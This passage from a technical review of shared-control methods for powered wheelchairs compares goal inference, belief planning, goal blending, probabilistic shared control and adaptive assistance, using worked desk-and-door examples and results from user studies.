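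Hüntemann also learned user models from recorded driving with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that fits a smooth curve to data and estimates the curve's uncertainty at each point. This method recognised the navigation plans of a woman with spastic quadriplegia, which causes stiffness and weakness in all four limbs. Most Bayesian methods don't model slips at the interface separately from the user's choice of command, but the personal error model that Gopinath and colleagues built for sip-and-puff devices does.

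### Acting on the most probable goal

A belief does not yet say where the chair should go. Demeester proposed and tested three rules for this.

- Maximum likelihood follows the trajectory that makes the user's signal most probable and ignores the prior. In the example, it chooses the desk on the first reading under either user model, since even 1.2 to 1 favours the desk. It would also follow a spasm at once.
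- Maximum a posteriori includes the prior and follows the trajectory with the highest belief. It stays with the door for one reading under the steady-handed model and for seven under the tremor model.
- The third rule treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a framework for choosing actions when something important, here the user's goal, is hidden. It weighs what each action would cost under every possible trajectory. Demeester used a greedy version, which optimises only the next step.

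The POMDP rule can choose a less probable goal. Suppose that wrongly entering the doorway is twice as bad for this user as wrongly turning to the desk, because backing out is hard. After one reading under the steady-handed model, the door has probability 0.57 and the desk 0.43. Heading for the door has an expected loss of 0.43 × 2 = 0.86, and heading for the desk has an expected loss of 0.57 × 1 = 0.57, so the chair turns to the desk.

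Carlson and Demiris, in *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair*, use a simpler predictor. A person marks targets such as doorways and desks on a map by hand, and a camera that reads paper markers on the ceiling tells the chair where it is. For every target, the software computes a confidence

C = e^(−d) × e^(−(2/π)·|θ − φ|)

where d is the distance to the target in metres, θ is the chair's heading and φ is the direction of the target, with angles in radians. If no target scores above 0.2, the chair gives no help towards any of them. Otherwise the highest score wins, and the software plans a short path to that target, lining the chair up with a doorway before it enters. Carlson and Demiris chose 0.2 by experiment, as a compromise between missed goals and false ones.

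This predictor does well in the wrong-goal case. From 2 m away, the door scores only e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 even though the chair faces it, so the user can turn towards the desk unhindered. If the chair drives straight at the desk, the door's score never rises above about 0.16, while the desk's score, if someone has marked it as a target, reaches 0.2 after about 70 cm. The door's low score at 2 m also means that the user whose hand slips there gets no help towards it. At 1.2 m from the door, help would have been available until the chair had turned about 37 degrees away, when the score would fall below the threshold.

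The formula uses the chair's position and heading rather than the joystick input. The heading changes more slowly than the joystick's position, which filters out brief jerks. But once the software starts to steer towards a target, its own steering raises the confidence in that target, as also happens with Dragan and Srinivasa's distance-based measure.

Any rule that commits to one goal can also leave the chair and the user steering in different directions. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) gives this as a reason for shared-control planners to consider more than the path to the most likely goal.

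### Planning over the whole belief

SmartWheeler, a powered wheelchair that researchers in Montreal fitted with sensors and a laptop, considers all the possible goals at once. In *A decision-theoretic approach for the collaborative control of a smart wheelchair*, Ghorbel, Pineau and colleagues adapted a method for SmartWheeler that Javdani and colleagues had developed for robot arms. The adapted method has four parts.

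1. The user model assumes that people prefer inputs that bring them cheaply to their goal but do not always choose the best one. The probability of an input u is e^(V − Q), where Q is the cost the user would expect after giving that input and V is a smoothed minimum of that cost over all inputs. In these terms, the 3 to 1 ratio in the example corresponds to a difference of 1.1 in V − Q between the two goals, and the 1.2 to 1 ratio to a difference of 0.18.
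2. The software multiplies these probabilities over time and applies Bayes' rule to get the belief b(g).
3. For each possible command a, it computes the cost of giving that command if the goal were g, and averages over the goals:

 Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a, u)

The controller sends the command a with the lowest average cost. Each cost includes a penalty k‖D(u) − a‖², where D(u) is the motion the joystick would command without assistance. A large k keeps the chair close to the user's command.

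A goal can have several intermediate targets, such as one for each way round an obstacle, and the planner uses whichever has the lowest remaining cost. If the user gives no joystick input, the chair stops.

Step 3 makes the chair cautious when the goals lie in very different directions. To see why, suppose that the cost of a goal is simply its distance and that the chair can move in any direction. The best command is then

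a = D(u) + P · Σ b(g) · e_g

where e_g is an arrow of length 1 pointing at goal g, and P is a constant that shrinks as k grows. The software adds a push to the user's command, and the length of the summed arrows sets its strength:

| Angle between two goals | Push if beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5 | Push if beliefs are 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 97% | 98% |
| 90° | 71% | 82% |
| 180° | 0% | 60% |

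When the software rates two goals as equally likely, the help it can give depends on where they are. If one is ahead and the other behind, the assistive commands toward them cancel and the user drives alone. If both are ahead, the software can help the user forward without identifying the right one. A rule that provides help only when one goal is clearly more likely would give none in either situation.

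The desk and the door are only 30 degrees apart as seen from the starting point, so the push is nearly at full strength from the beginning, but its direction changes. With the steady-handed model, it points 6 degrees left at first, 13 degrees after one reading and 21 degrees after two, while the most-probable-goal rule would make it jump from 0 to 30 degrees. The gradual turn is gentler, but it points the push at the doorpost for a while. If the goals stayed equally probable and the chair drove midway between them, they would be 90 degrees apart only after 1.5 m, when the chair would be about 55 cm from the wall and need 42 cm to stop.

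SmartWheeler therefore relies on other software to avoid the post. A standard path planner finds collision-free routes to the targets, and a separate check simulates the current command over twice the stopping distance. If the simulation shows a collision, the check slows the chair and warns the user. Eight volunteers from the university had no collisions in this mode, although they drove more slowly on average than with the joystick alone.

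*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) compared this kind of planning with command averaging on a simulated robot arm. With a single goal, the planner behaves the same as an averaging rule that gives the robot full control when it is confident, so the researchers added an obstacle and gave the goal object three possible grasps. A program then searched for as many different outcomes as possible. It covered 69 percent of the range of possible outcomes under averaging and 47 percent under belief planning, and many of the outcomes under averaging were collisions. This supports the argument that averaging two safe commands can be unsafe, but because the program deliberately searched for these scenarios, the result doesn't show how often such collisions would happen to a person.

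### Planning without trying to learn more

Solving a POMDP exactly takes too much computation for a chair that must respond many times a second. Ghorbel and colleagues approximate the solution with hindsight optimisation, also known as QMDP. For each possible goal, the software evaluates each action as if the goal would be certain from the next step onwards. This takes about as much computation as planning for a known goal, but because the method assumes the goal will soon be known, it doesn't choose actions to help identify it.

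In the tremor example, slowing down would help the software infer the user's goal. At 0.5 m/s it gets about six readings before the chair must brake, but it needs eight. At 0.25 m/s the chair stops in about 10 cm, so there is time for about fifteen readings, and the belief favours the desk after only one metre. A planner that valued information might accept this delay. Hindsight optimisation gives the extra information no value, so the chair slows only if the user, the penalty or the collision check makes it. It also gives no value to information gained by asking the user "Desk?" or by nudging the chair to see how the user corrects, as Bell and colleagues did.

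The chair's movement can also show the user which goal it has inferred. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot arm balances progress towards the inferred goal against making that goal clear from its motion. The researchers found that otherwise people keep steering after the robot has inferred their goal correctly, because they can't tell that it has. A wheelchair could similarly line up with a doorway early, but a sweeping approach takes floor space that a small room may not have. Some of Ghorbel and colleagues' volunteers asked for SmartWheeler to explain itself when it chose a direction other than theirs, and Hüntemann concluded that effective shared control requires two-way communication when the user and the chair disagree.

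### When the user's goal is not on the list

All these methods rely on the weak premise that the user's true goal is on the software's list of candidates. Ghorbel and colleagues state this as an assumption. All three targets in Carlson and Demiris's experiment were doorways. Anyone who wants to look out of a window or stop to talk to a passer-by has a goal that is not on the list.

Bayes' rule can raise the belief in a wrong goal when the user's real goal is not on the list. Suppose the only listed goals are a door and a desk, and the user steers right, away from the door and towards an unlisted window. The reading is improbable for both listed goals, say 0.05 if the user wants the door and 0.01 if they want the desk. After rescaling, the belief in the door rises from 0.8 to 0.95, because the reading is five times as likely if the user wants the door.

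A designer can add "somewhere else" to the list of possible goals. In one example, the door has a prior of 0.76, the desk 0.19 and "somewhere else" 0.05, and any reading has probability 0.2 if the goal is somewhere else. The belief in "somewhere else" is 0.20 after one reading, 0.51 after two and 0.81 after three. The software can then stop helping and leave the steering to the user. But a spasm to the right has the same effect, so the chair would return full control when the user's hand is least reliable.

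Carlson and Demiris's threshold also allows for unknown goals. Their scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low at once. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) cites SARI, a system that learns from repeated interactions and returns control when the user attempts an unfamiliar task.

SmartWheeler's behaviour with unreachable goals shows both the danger and a partial safeguard. Ghorbel and colleagues set up four goals. When all four were reachable, the software helped a user who was turning right towards one of them. The researchers then moved two goals to places that no path reached. The software could no longer compute a value for those two, and it helped the user towards the nearest remaining goal. When all four goals were unreachable, it gave no help with direction, and the user steered with only the collision check active.

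The last result is desirable. The middle one is risky, because a goal drops off the list when its path is blocked, even if the user still wants it. In the wanted-contact case, a planner that treats the half-closed door as a wall finds no route to the room beyond. If the desk is the only other goal, it then receives all the belief, and the software starts helping the user towards the desk while they are trying to push the door open.

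### Blending goals instead of commands

Another approach needs neither a list nor a user model. Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, combine the user's input with the software's before any motor command exists. The joystick moves a point that stays 2 m from the chair, and the software steers towards that point:

1. Pushing the stick sideways swings the point round the chair. If the user lets go, the point keeps its direction in the room and the chair turns to face it.
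2. The software averages the point's position over the past second, which smooths the signal.
3. If obstacles make the position costly, the software shifts the point to a cheaper position nearby. The shift combines a push away from the obstacles with a pull in the direction in which the user has recently been moving the point.
4. An ordinary path planner drives the chair to the adjusted point.

The user's input can therefore always change the goal, but never directly produces an unsafe motor command. In the wrong-goal case, a point 2 m away and 30 degrees to the left lies just in front of the wall, a metre left of the door's centre. The software may move the point back from the wall a little, but the chair goes to the desk because no belief about the door prevents it. A slip of the hand is harder to undo, because the point does not spring back with the stick and the user has to steer it back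 to the right.

Jiang and colleagues compared this with the efficiency-weighted averaging of Urdiales and colleagues. Twenty students aged 20 to 35 drove a simulated wheelchair with a game controller. The researchers drew a path on the simulated floor for the students to follow and measured how far the chair strayed from it. Neither system had access to the path. In a scene with an open approach to a door, the two systems performed about equally well.

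In the other scene, two pedestrians stood near the door and the path turned sharply just in front of it. Goal blending kept the chair significantly closer to the path, with less steering and a shorter travel time. Participants backed up a mean of 2.29 times with averaging and 0.12 times with goal blending. Averaging largely discarded the user's command just when they needed it, because the turn scored badly on the safety measure that sets the weights. There were no collisions. The few participants who backed up with goal blending had all failed with averaging first, and they said they were trying to avoid another failure.

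The result is strong evidence against that particular averaging rule in a tight space. But the autonomy in the averaging system always aimed at a point 2 m straight ahead, so a version with good goal inference might have done better. The participants were also young and used a precise controller. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that goal blending needs frequent steering, and expect that placing the goal point further away would reduce the steering but make the system less responsive. For someone who steers by sip-and-puff, a system that can infer from two or three inputs that they want to go through the door may be worth using despite occasional wrong guesses.

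### Goals from vision and language models

Recent work tries to build the list of possible goals automatically. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses a depth camera on a robot arm's hand to find objects the user might want, so nobody has to enter them in advance. *Casper* (2025) uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, to infer what a robot's remote operator intends. According to *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, Casper proposes an action and waits for the user to confirm it.

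On a wheelchair, such a model could add the light switch, the window and the passer-by to the list, and it could use common-sense knowledge that NavChair's builders had to enter by hand. But *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* reports that the top-ranked guess often switches back and forth over time. Weighing all the guesses, as SmartWheeler does, would make the resulting changes of direction less abrupt. Speed is another problem, because a model as slow as the one in Zhang and colleagues' simulated chair might make only one prediction before the chair in the test cases has to brake. Asking the user to confirm by voice wouldn't suit the many disabled people who can't rely on speech.

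Other methods predict the path directly, without a list of possible goals. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) describes one for wheelchair users based on a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, here possible future paths. If it generates twenty paths and fourteen lead to the door, that amounts to a 0.7 probability that the user is heading for the door. Such a model still depends on the driving it was trained on, so a user who steers differently faces the same problem as Hüntemann's user who cannot steer left.

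## Combining probability distributions instead of commands

A model that generates twenty possible paths for the user doesn't have to reduce them to one before the autonomy responds. The autonomy can also keep several motions in play, and Trautman proposed combining the two sets directly. His method, probabilistic shared control, multiplies three factors:

p(h, r, e) ∝ A(h, r) × p(h | user's input) × p(r, e | sensor data)

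Here h is the path the user intends, r is the path the chair will take, and e stands for the paths of the people and obstacles nearby.

- The user factor, p(h | user's input), is high for paths that the user plausibly wants, given the input so far.
- The safety factor, p(r, e | sensor data), is high for chair paths that make progress and keep clear of everything else. It assumes that pedestrians and the chair make room for each other, so a busy corridor still contains usable paths.
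- The agreement term, A(h, r) = exp(−(h − r)²/(2γ)), is 1 when the chair does what the user intends and falls as the two paths diverge. A larger γ tolerates more disagreement.

The software looks for the combination of h, r and e with the highest product, sends the first step of r to the motors, and repeats the search when new data arrive. Trautman's model treats the stick reading as evidence of what the user intends, so it allows for the user having meant something slightly different. The user's likely intentions affect which of the autonomy's paths is chosen, whereas an averaging system picks the autonomy's command before it takes the user into account.

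### Averaging as a special case

Trautman proved that this model produces the usual weighted average under two simplifications. First, the software takes the user's command q literally, so h equals q with certainty. Second, it replaces the autonomy's whole distribution with a single Gaussian (bell curve) centered on its best command u, with standard deviation s_A. Only r is then left to choose.

1. The product to maximise is exp(−(r − q)²/(2γ)) × exp(−(r − u)²/(2s_A²)).
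2. This is the same as minimising (r − q)²/γ + (r − u)²/s_A², which is lowest where (r − q)/γ + (r − u)/s_A² = 0.
3. Solving for r gives r = (s_A²·q + γ·u) / (s_A² + γ).

This is the averaging rule û = (1 − α)q + αu, with

α = γ / (γ + s_A²)

The autonomy's share rises when the agreement term is loose or when the autonomy's confidence in its command is high. Suppose the commands are headings and s_A is 2 degrees. With a tolerance of 2 degrees, γ is 4 and α is 0.5. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, γ is 100 and α is 0.96. The formula also gives a reason for weights that rise with the robot's confidence, like Dragan and Srinivasa's, because higher confidence means a smaller s_A.

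Giving up the literal reading of the stick doesn't change the form of the result. If the user's intention follows a bell curve around q with standard deviation s_U, the same steps lead to

α = (γ + s_U²) / (γ + s_U² + s_A²)

When the user's hand is shakier, the autonomy's command gets more weight, but the chair still averages the two commands. It can do something other than average only if at least one distribution has more than one peak.

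Trautman also uses the model to criticise systems that infer a goal from the user's input, plan towards it, and average the planned command with the same input. Suppose the stick points 30 degrees left and the software uses that to shift its proposal from straight ahead to 10 degrees left. An equal average gives 20 degrees left, and the stick has influenced the result twice. A designer could lower the user's share to compensate, but Trautman sees no principled way to decide by how much. He instead samples possible user paths, weights each by its probability, and computes the safe response to all of them together. As the sample grows, the result approaches that of the full model.

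### Several peaks

According to the central theorem, averaging is suboptimal in agreement, safety and efficiency if either the user's or the autonomy's distribution has several peaks. The result holds for any definition of agreement. In the proof, each distribution is a sum of bell curves. Averaging keeps only the largest curve from each sum, and the best combination may involve a curve it drops. If the two largest curves lie close together, averaging still gives the right answer, but Trautman regards this as the exception.

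"Optimal" here means having the highest value of the three-factor product, so the theorem proves that averaging doesn't solve the problem as Trautman poses it. The 2015 paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether users would drive better with his solution.

Trautman illustrates the theorem with three drawings of an obstacle field that has several safe routes, one of which the autonomy rates highest.

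| The user's predicted path | Averaging | Probabilistic shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, close to the autonomy's second-best route | Unsafe with equal weights; otherwise overrides the user or gives no help | Takes the second-best route, close to the user's |
| Unsafe, about equally far from two safe routes | Avoids a collision only if the autonomy has nearly all the control | Takes one of the two safe routes |
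| Ambiguous, with two likely paths | Combines the user's likeliest path with the autonomy's favourite, which may conflict | Probably takes a safe route that lies near one of the user's likely paths |

The unsafe path resembles the earlier example of a stick pointing at a pillar between two equal gaps. Probabilistic shared control has the same tie in that case.

### The desk, the door and the spread of the user's input

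In the wrong-goal case, the autonomy might keep two options, the door straight ahead with weight 0.8 and the desk 30 degrees to the left with weight 0.2. Suppose each is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so that nearly all the door curve lies within the 4 degrees that clear both posts. With a stick reading that is d degrees from an option, the option's score is proportional to

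weight × exp(−d² / (2(γ + s_U² + s_A²)))

The stick points straight at the desk, so the desk keeps its full 0.2. The door's score depends on how far the software thinks the stick may stray from what the user means. With a tolerance of 5 degrees (γ = 25), the scores are:

| Assumed spread of the user's input, s_U | Door | Desk | The chair heads for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 0.006 | 0.20 | The desk |
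| 15° | 0.14 | 0.20 | The desk |
| 20° | 0.28 | 0.20 | The door |
| 25° | 0.40 | 0.20 | The door |

For a user with a fairly steady hand, the option nearest the stick direction is chosen, even though the autonomy gives the door four times as much weight as the desk. The chair goes to the desk, whereas averaging the two commands would have sent it towards the doorpost. In the case where the user's hand slipped, a wide spread gives the right result and the chair continues through the door.

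The table applies whether the user wants the desk or their hand slipped, so with a spread of 8 degrees the chair goes to the desk even after a slip, and with a spread of 25 degrees it goes through the door even when the user wants the desk. As with goal inference, the designer can choose the spread for each user. No single spread suits a user whose hand is usually steady but sometimes jerks, because a single bell curve has to be either narrow or wide. A curve with a narrow centre and long tails would describe that user better.

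This depends on the desk being among the autonomy's options. If the door is the only option, the distribution has one peak and the model goes back to averaging. With a spread of 8 degrees, α is then 0.96, and the chair drives through the door against the user's wishes.

Choosing between peaks also makes the motion less smooth. With a spread of 15 degrees, the chair turns to the desk if the stick is more than about 27 degrees left and otherwise goes to the door. A hand that wavers by 2 degrees around that angle could change the intended heading by almost 30 degrees. With averaging and a fixed α, the same waver would change the heading by less than 2 degrees.

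When the user wants the wheelchair to touch a half-closed door, the safety factor gives almost no weight to a path that does so, and pushing harder on the stick doesn't help. The designer would have to add slow contact as an option with its own weight.

### Most probable and safe

Trautman expects the safety factor to give unsafe options a weight close to zero. This keeps the peaks safe, but the chosen motion can lie to one side of a peak. A bell curve never reaches zero, so strong enough user input can pull the result out of the safe range. If the door is the only option, the software takes the joystick direction literally, and the tolerance is 2 degrees, the most probable heading is 15 degrees left, which leads into the post. A designer can prevent this by removing every colliding motion before the search.

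The search also assumes the most probable behaviour of everyone else. If a pedestrian will step left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, the selected combination may have the pedestrian going left and the chair passing on the right. In four cases out of ten, the two would then head for the same space. Frequent replanning reduces the danger, but the rule gives no extra weight to how bad the less likely outcome would be. Planning over the whole belief accounts for this by averaging the cost over the possibilities.

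The height of a peak also matters, and narrow peaks are taller. A desk allows a wider range of approach headings than a door. If the desk's curve has a standard deviation of 8 degrees instead of 2, with the same weight of 0.2, its peak is only a quarter as high because the same probability is spread over more headings. The system then chooses the door once the assumed spread of the user's input passes about 12 degrees, instead of about 17.

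### Tests with switches instead of a joystick

*Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), the first comparison of the two approaches for wheelchairs, used a joystick and found probabilistic shared control safer than averaging, particularly for novice users. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues added head arrays and sip-and-puff switches in a simulator study the same year, *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*.

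One method replaces the autonomy's smooth distribution with a list of collision-free pairs of speed and turning rate from a dynamic-window planner, extended to handle reversing and turning on the spot. Each pair is scored for heading, clearance and speed, and the scores act as probabilities. The chair can only carry out pairs on this list, so the result is as safe as the planner, whatever the user does. This prevents the combined command from moving away from a safe peak in the distribution to an unsafe value.

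The user model depended on the input device. For the joystick, the software used the command exactly as given. Head arrays and sip-and-puff switches can indicate only eight directions, so the software treated a turn command as a range of turns around the indicated one, with a wider range for sip-and-puff. A straight command meant exactly straight, because allowing a range there made the chair turn when the user clearly didn't want it to.

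The planner's goal was a point 1 m away in the direction of the user's command, so the command affected the planner's scores and then counted again in the agreement term. Trautman had criticised this double use. With this goal, the software also had no separate estimate of whether the user wanted to reach a door, so it would have headed for the desk in both the wrong-goal and the slipped-hand cases.

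For comparison, Ezeh and colleagues built an averaging controller with

α = e^(−C × clearance)

so that the planner gained control as obstacles came closer. They set C to give the planner very strong control near obstacles, which made this a demanding competitor.

Thirteen able-bodied people aged 23 to 30 sat in a stationary wheelchair and drove a virtual one through a corridor with several tight spots, an open space and a narrow doorway. Each drove the course once under each of nine conditions, in varied order, with up to ten minutes of practice before each. Three people couldn't complete the course with sip-and-puff, and the researchers analysed the other ten. The mean number of collisions, with its spread, was:

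| Device | No help | Probabilistic shared control | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff | 29.00 ± 22.50 | 5.36 ± 3.47 | 9.4 ± 14.06 |
| Head array | 8.55 ± 8.09 | 2.20 ± 1.32 | 1.33 ± 0.71 |

Both methods reduced collisions significantly compared with no assistance. Neither helped significantly with the joystick, which these participants could already use well. With sip-and-puff, probabilistic shared control led to fewer collisions on average, but the spread under averaging was larger than the mean, which suggests that a few people had a very bad run. Ezeh and colleagues describe the two methods as similar overall.

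The averages may not all cover the same ten people, because ten whole-number counts can't average 5.36 or 8.55, though eleven can. Leaving out those who couldn't finish with sip-and-puff also removed the drivers who found it hardest.

With sip-and-puff, participants rated probabilistic shared control significantly more useful than no help, with averaging in between. With the head array, they generally preferred averaging and rated it better for becoming skilful quickly. Averaging also shortened the distance they drove with the head array, from about 72 to 65 m. Ezeh and colleagues suggest that averaging was easier to learn because it restricted movement less. Workload ratings didn't differ between the kinds of help for any device.

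Collisions still occurred under probabilistic shared control because its safety guarantee depends on the planner. The squares of the planner's obstacle map were about as large as the clearance the chair needed in the tight parts of the corridor, so a motion that looked free on the map could still scrape a wall.

In the doctoral thesis *Shared Control for Wheelchair Interfaces*, Ezeh later tested the method with end users in simulation and in the real world, and concluded that it was safer than averaging for difficult tasks and hard-to-use interfaces. This agrees with the sip-and-puff result and is a narrower claim than saying the method is better overall.

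Ezeh and colleagues still chose many parameters by hand in the simulator study, although Trautman had argued that the laws of probability would replace hand-picked blending weights. They set γ by trial, chose the spreads for the two switch devices, and tuned the planner's scores to favour sharp turns around obstacles. These parameters are easier to interpret than α alone, and someone could in principle measure the spread of a user's input. But driving data alone can't determine γ, because it sets how far the chair may depart from the user's intention, which is a choice about authority.

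*Probabilistic Shared Control for a Smart Wheelchair* (Teodorescu, Zhang and Carlson, 2019) continued this line of work with a framework based on a stochastic model, which assigns probabilities to what may happen. Such models need a lot of computation. For example, twenty user paths and twenty chair paths make 400 pairs to score at every update, and five pedestrians with two likely paths each raise that to 12,800 combinations.

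### A learned set of options

*Robot Trajectron V2* argues that most wheelchair versions describe the user with one bell curve around the current input, which leaves out the several routes a person might have in mind. Its neural network uses the path so far and a map of goals and obstacles to predict where the user is likely to go next, producing one bell curve for each likely manoeuvre.

When a new command arrives, the software raises the weight of the manoeuvres that fit it and shifts each curve towards it. Within one manoeuvre, the user's share of the shift is

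s_A² / (s_A² + s_I²)

where s_A is the spread of the predicted motion and s_I is the assumed noise of the input device. This is the same averaging formula as before, applied separately to each option. The software then searches for the most probable sequence of motions and gives any sequence that hits an obstacle a probability of zero.

Twenty-six novices used four arrow keys to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to a given target, while other possible targets acted as distractors. Each person made 20 runs with each of three methods, in random order. The alternative assistance method combined hindsight optimisation, the approach used on SmartWheeler, with attractive and repulsive forces.

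| Method | Reached the target | Collided | Ran out of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Hindsight optimisation with forces | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
| *Robot Trajectron V2* | 97.3% | 0% | 2.7% |

Nineteen participants preferred *Robot Trajectron V2* and one preferred hindsight optimisation, which others called too aggressive. Hindsight optimisation pulled the robot towards distractors near the true target and sometimes held it at one the user was only passing through. The forces also made the robot bounce in narrow passages, so the comparison doesn't show how a belief planner with better obstacle avoidance would have performed. Unlike a wheelchair, the robot could move in any direction at up to 3 m/s.

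The 2.7 percent amounts to about 14 of 520 runs. In the failures the researchers examined, the software either prevented the user from taking another way around an obstacle or became overconfident about a distractor and trapped the robot beside it. They had trained the network on 900,000 paths from a route planner because they couldn't collect that much human driving data, and they blame the failures on movements that people make and the planner doesn't.

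Another experiment came close to the wrong-goal case. A monkey with electrodes implanted in its brain steered a virtual robot towards a target, which moved when the robot was about halfway there. Over nearly 1,800 runs, the monkey reached the new target 79.7 percent of the time without help and 67.4 percent of the time with it. In an earlier test with a fixed obstacle, help had raised the success rate of two monkeys from 42.0 to 71.5 percent.

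The formula for the user's share explains how the software could override a late change of mind. Suppose high confidence in the first target has reduced s_A to 2 degrees, while the software assumes 10 degrees of noise in the input. The user's share is then 4 percent, so a command 30 degrees to the left shifts that option by only about 1 degree. The command can still change the outcome by raising the weight of another manoeuvre, but by then the alternatives may have almost no weight. The monkey often succeeded when it turned soon after the switch and failed when it turned at the last moment.

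The researchers propose training the software on each user's own driving, which should reduce the mismatch between planned paths and human ones. It could also make the software assign higher probability to the user's usual routes. Someone who goes through the same door every day would then have to overcome a stronger prediction when they want to go to the desk instead.

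## Adjusting the amount of help to the user

Most of the schemes described so far have a setting whose right value depends on the user, such as the caregiver's factor k in the efficiency-weighted average or the assumed spread of the user's input. The right value also changes over time, because people learn, tire and sometimes get worse. Designers adjust the help on three time scales.

| When the help changes | Evidence for the change | What changes |
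|---|---|---|
| Once, when a clinician fits the chair | Clinical tests and a trial drive | The user's overall share, and which assistance modes the chair has |
| Over days or weeks | How well the user drives in each kind of situation | The user's share in those situations |
| Within seconds | Commands, stops, blocked commands, heart rate | The strength of the help at that moment |

### A level set at the fitting

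Argall envisages therapists fitting autonomy options as they now fit seating. The user chooses a set of behaviours, and each comes with its own blending rule and starting values. Machine learning would then adjust those values, for instance by raising the user's share of control as their driving improves. The learning needs feedback from the user, who may be able to give it only through the device they drive with. Argall had not yet finished the adaptive part, so the published test runs don't cover it.

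*Efficiency based collaborative control modulated by biometrics for wheelchair assisted navigation* (Fernández-Carmona, Fernández-Espejo and colleagues) describes two patients at the hospital in Rome who got through a door only when k was lowered to 25 percent, which gave the robot more control. One was an 82-year-old woman with severe cognitive impairment (3.1 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination). Driving alone, she turned into the door frame and kept pushing ahead. With k at 50 percent, her commands scored badly but still drove the chair into the frame. The doctors asked for more robot control, and at 25 percent she drove about 6 m in 35 seconds. The other patient was an 84-year-old man with much better cognition (19.4 out of 30).

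The researchers attributed the man's trouble partly to stress and to his unfamiliarity with the chair. Practice might resolve both, but a fixed k stays at 25 percent until someone changes it.

### A profile of skill

*On the construction of a skill-based wheelchair navigation profile* (Urdiales, 2013) argues that a diagnosis is a poor guide to how much help someone needs. The alternative is to compare each user's performance with that of other wheelchair users in the same spot. Fdez-Carmona and colleagues explain how they built and used such a benchmark.

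1. Over three years, more than 80 volunteers, most of them inpatients in Rome, drove without assistance while the chair recorded its laser readings, the goal's position, the joystick and the heading.
2. The software sorted these moments by the layout of obstacles and then by the chair's heading relative to the goal. This gave 32 kinds of situation.
3. For each kind, it averaged the volunteers' commands, giving efficient commands more weight. The resulting prototype has an efficiency of its own, between 36 and 99 percent depending on the situation.
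4. When a new user drives, the software finds the matching situation and subtracts the prototype's efficiency from the user's. If the two are equal, k is 50 percent. It rises if the user does better and falls if the user does worse.

The motor command is the efficiency-weighted average described earlier, except that k now varies. Users are compared with what people achieve, so a user who scores 50 percent in a spot where the prototype's score is 48 percent keeps slightly more than the default share of control.

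Nine inpatients drove the same path with k fixed at 50 percent and with k varying. On average, varying k cut the robot's contribution from 67 to 55 percent, raised efficiency from 35 to 65 percent, and shortened completion time from about 133 to 52 seconds. One man with good cognition had been resisting the chair's motion, and the mismatch between his commands and that motion fell from 21.5 to 0.8 percent.

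The cause of these gains is unclear. Each patient's average k in the variable version was between 40 and 53 percent, close to the fixed value, so a different overall level of help can't explain them. Better timing of the help could explain them, but so could practice, because the paper doesn't report which version each patient drove first. The profiling method can record a person's strengths and weaknesses as they drive, and a chair could use that record to help more at left turns than in corridors. But the trial compared single drives, so it didn't test a record that grows over weeks.

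*Shared Control of an Electric Wheelchair Considering Physical Functions and Driving Motivation* (Xi and Shino, 2020) adapts the help by trial and error over repeated drives, following the example of a driving coach who steps in only when necessary. The software learns separate shares of control for forward speed and turning, since a user with a weak thumb may manage one and not the other. After each step it receives a reward with four parts: progress towards the goal, smoothness, arrival without a collision, and the user's participation. The participation part subtracts points in proportion to α, the autonomy's share of control, so the software learns to help sparingly.

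Ten volunteers tried this in virtual reality, in a corridor 1.2 m wide with a left turn. They had no impairments, so Xi and Shino limited their thumb movement with a splint or tripled the effect of long steering inputs. In one example, by the seventh drive the planner took over most of the turning partway round the corner, while the volunteer kept most of the control over speed. The system learns how to share control at each position in the corridor, so it has to learn again in a new room. In simulation, learning took about ten drives with a map of 20 cm squares and more than 30 with 10 cm squares.

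### Help that changes within seconds

Carlson and colleagues built the controller, described earlier, whose assistance factor strengthens its obstacle avoidance when the user is struggling. The update rule makes this factor, A, rise much faster than it falls:

A ← 0.99·A + 0.1·μ

Here μ combines the three signs of difficulty: frequent commands, blocked commands and standing still. If μ jumps to 1, A rises from 0 to its maximum of 1 in about a second. Once the difficulty ends, A takes seven seconds to halve. A constant μ of 0.1 also eventually raises A to its maximum, so mild but persistent difficulty leads to full help.

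Compared with a "virtual bumper" that only blocked movements towards obstacles, this controller reduced the median time to finish the simulated course from 537 to 464 seconds and the median number of commands from 615 to 492. Workload ratings also fell, and most of the 18 participants strongly preferred this controller. Carlson and colleagues credit the adaptation, because users of an earlier wheelchair with non-adapting help had mostly preferred to drive without help. However, the study didn't test a version with A held constant, so it can't separate the benefit of adapting the help from the benefit of steering help in general.

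Performance measures like these can also worsen for reasons unrelated to difficulty driving. A user who stops to chat with a neighbour increases the stationary time and gets more help on setting off.

Heart rate is another possible trigger. After their hospital trials, Fernández-Carmona and colleagues had five healthy people steer a small robot while wearing a pulse sensor. The value of k ranged from 25 percent when the pulse was high to 75 percent when it was calm. Pulse tended to rise near obstacles and at the door, where help is useful. But some people had a higher pulse than others, so they had less control throughout. Participants also knew that their share of control depended on how well they drove, which made them more attentive and more nervous.

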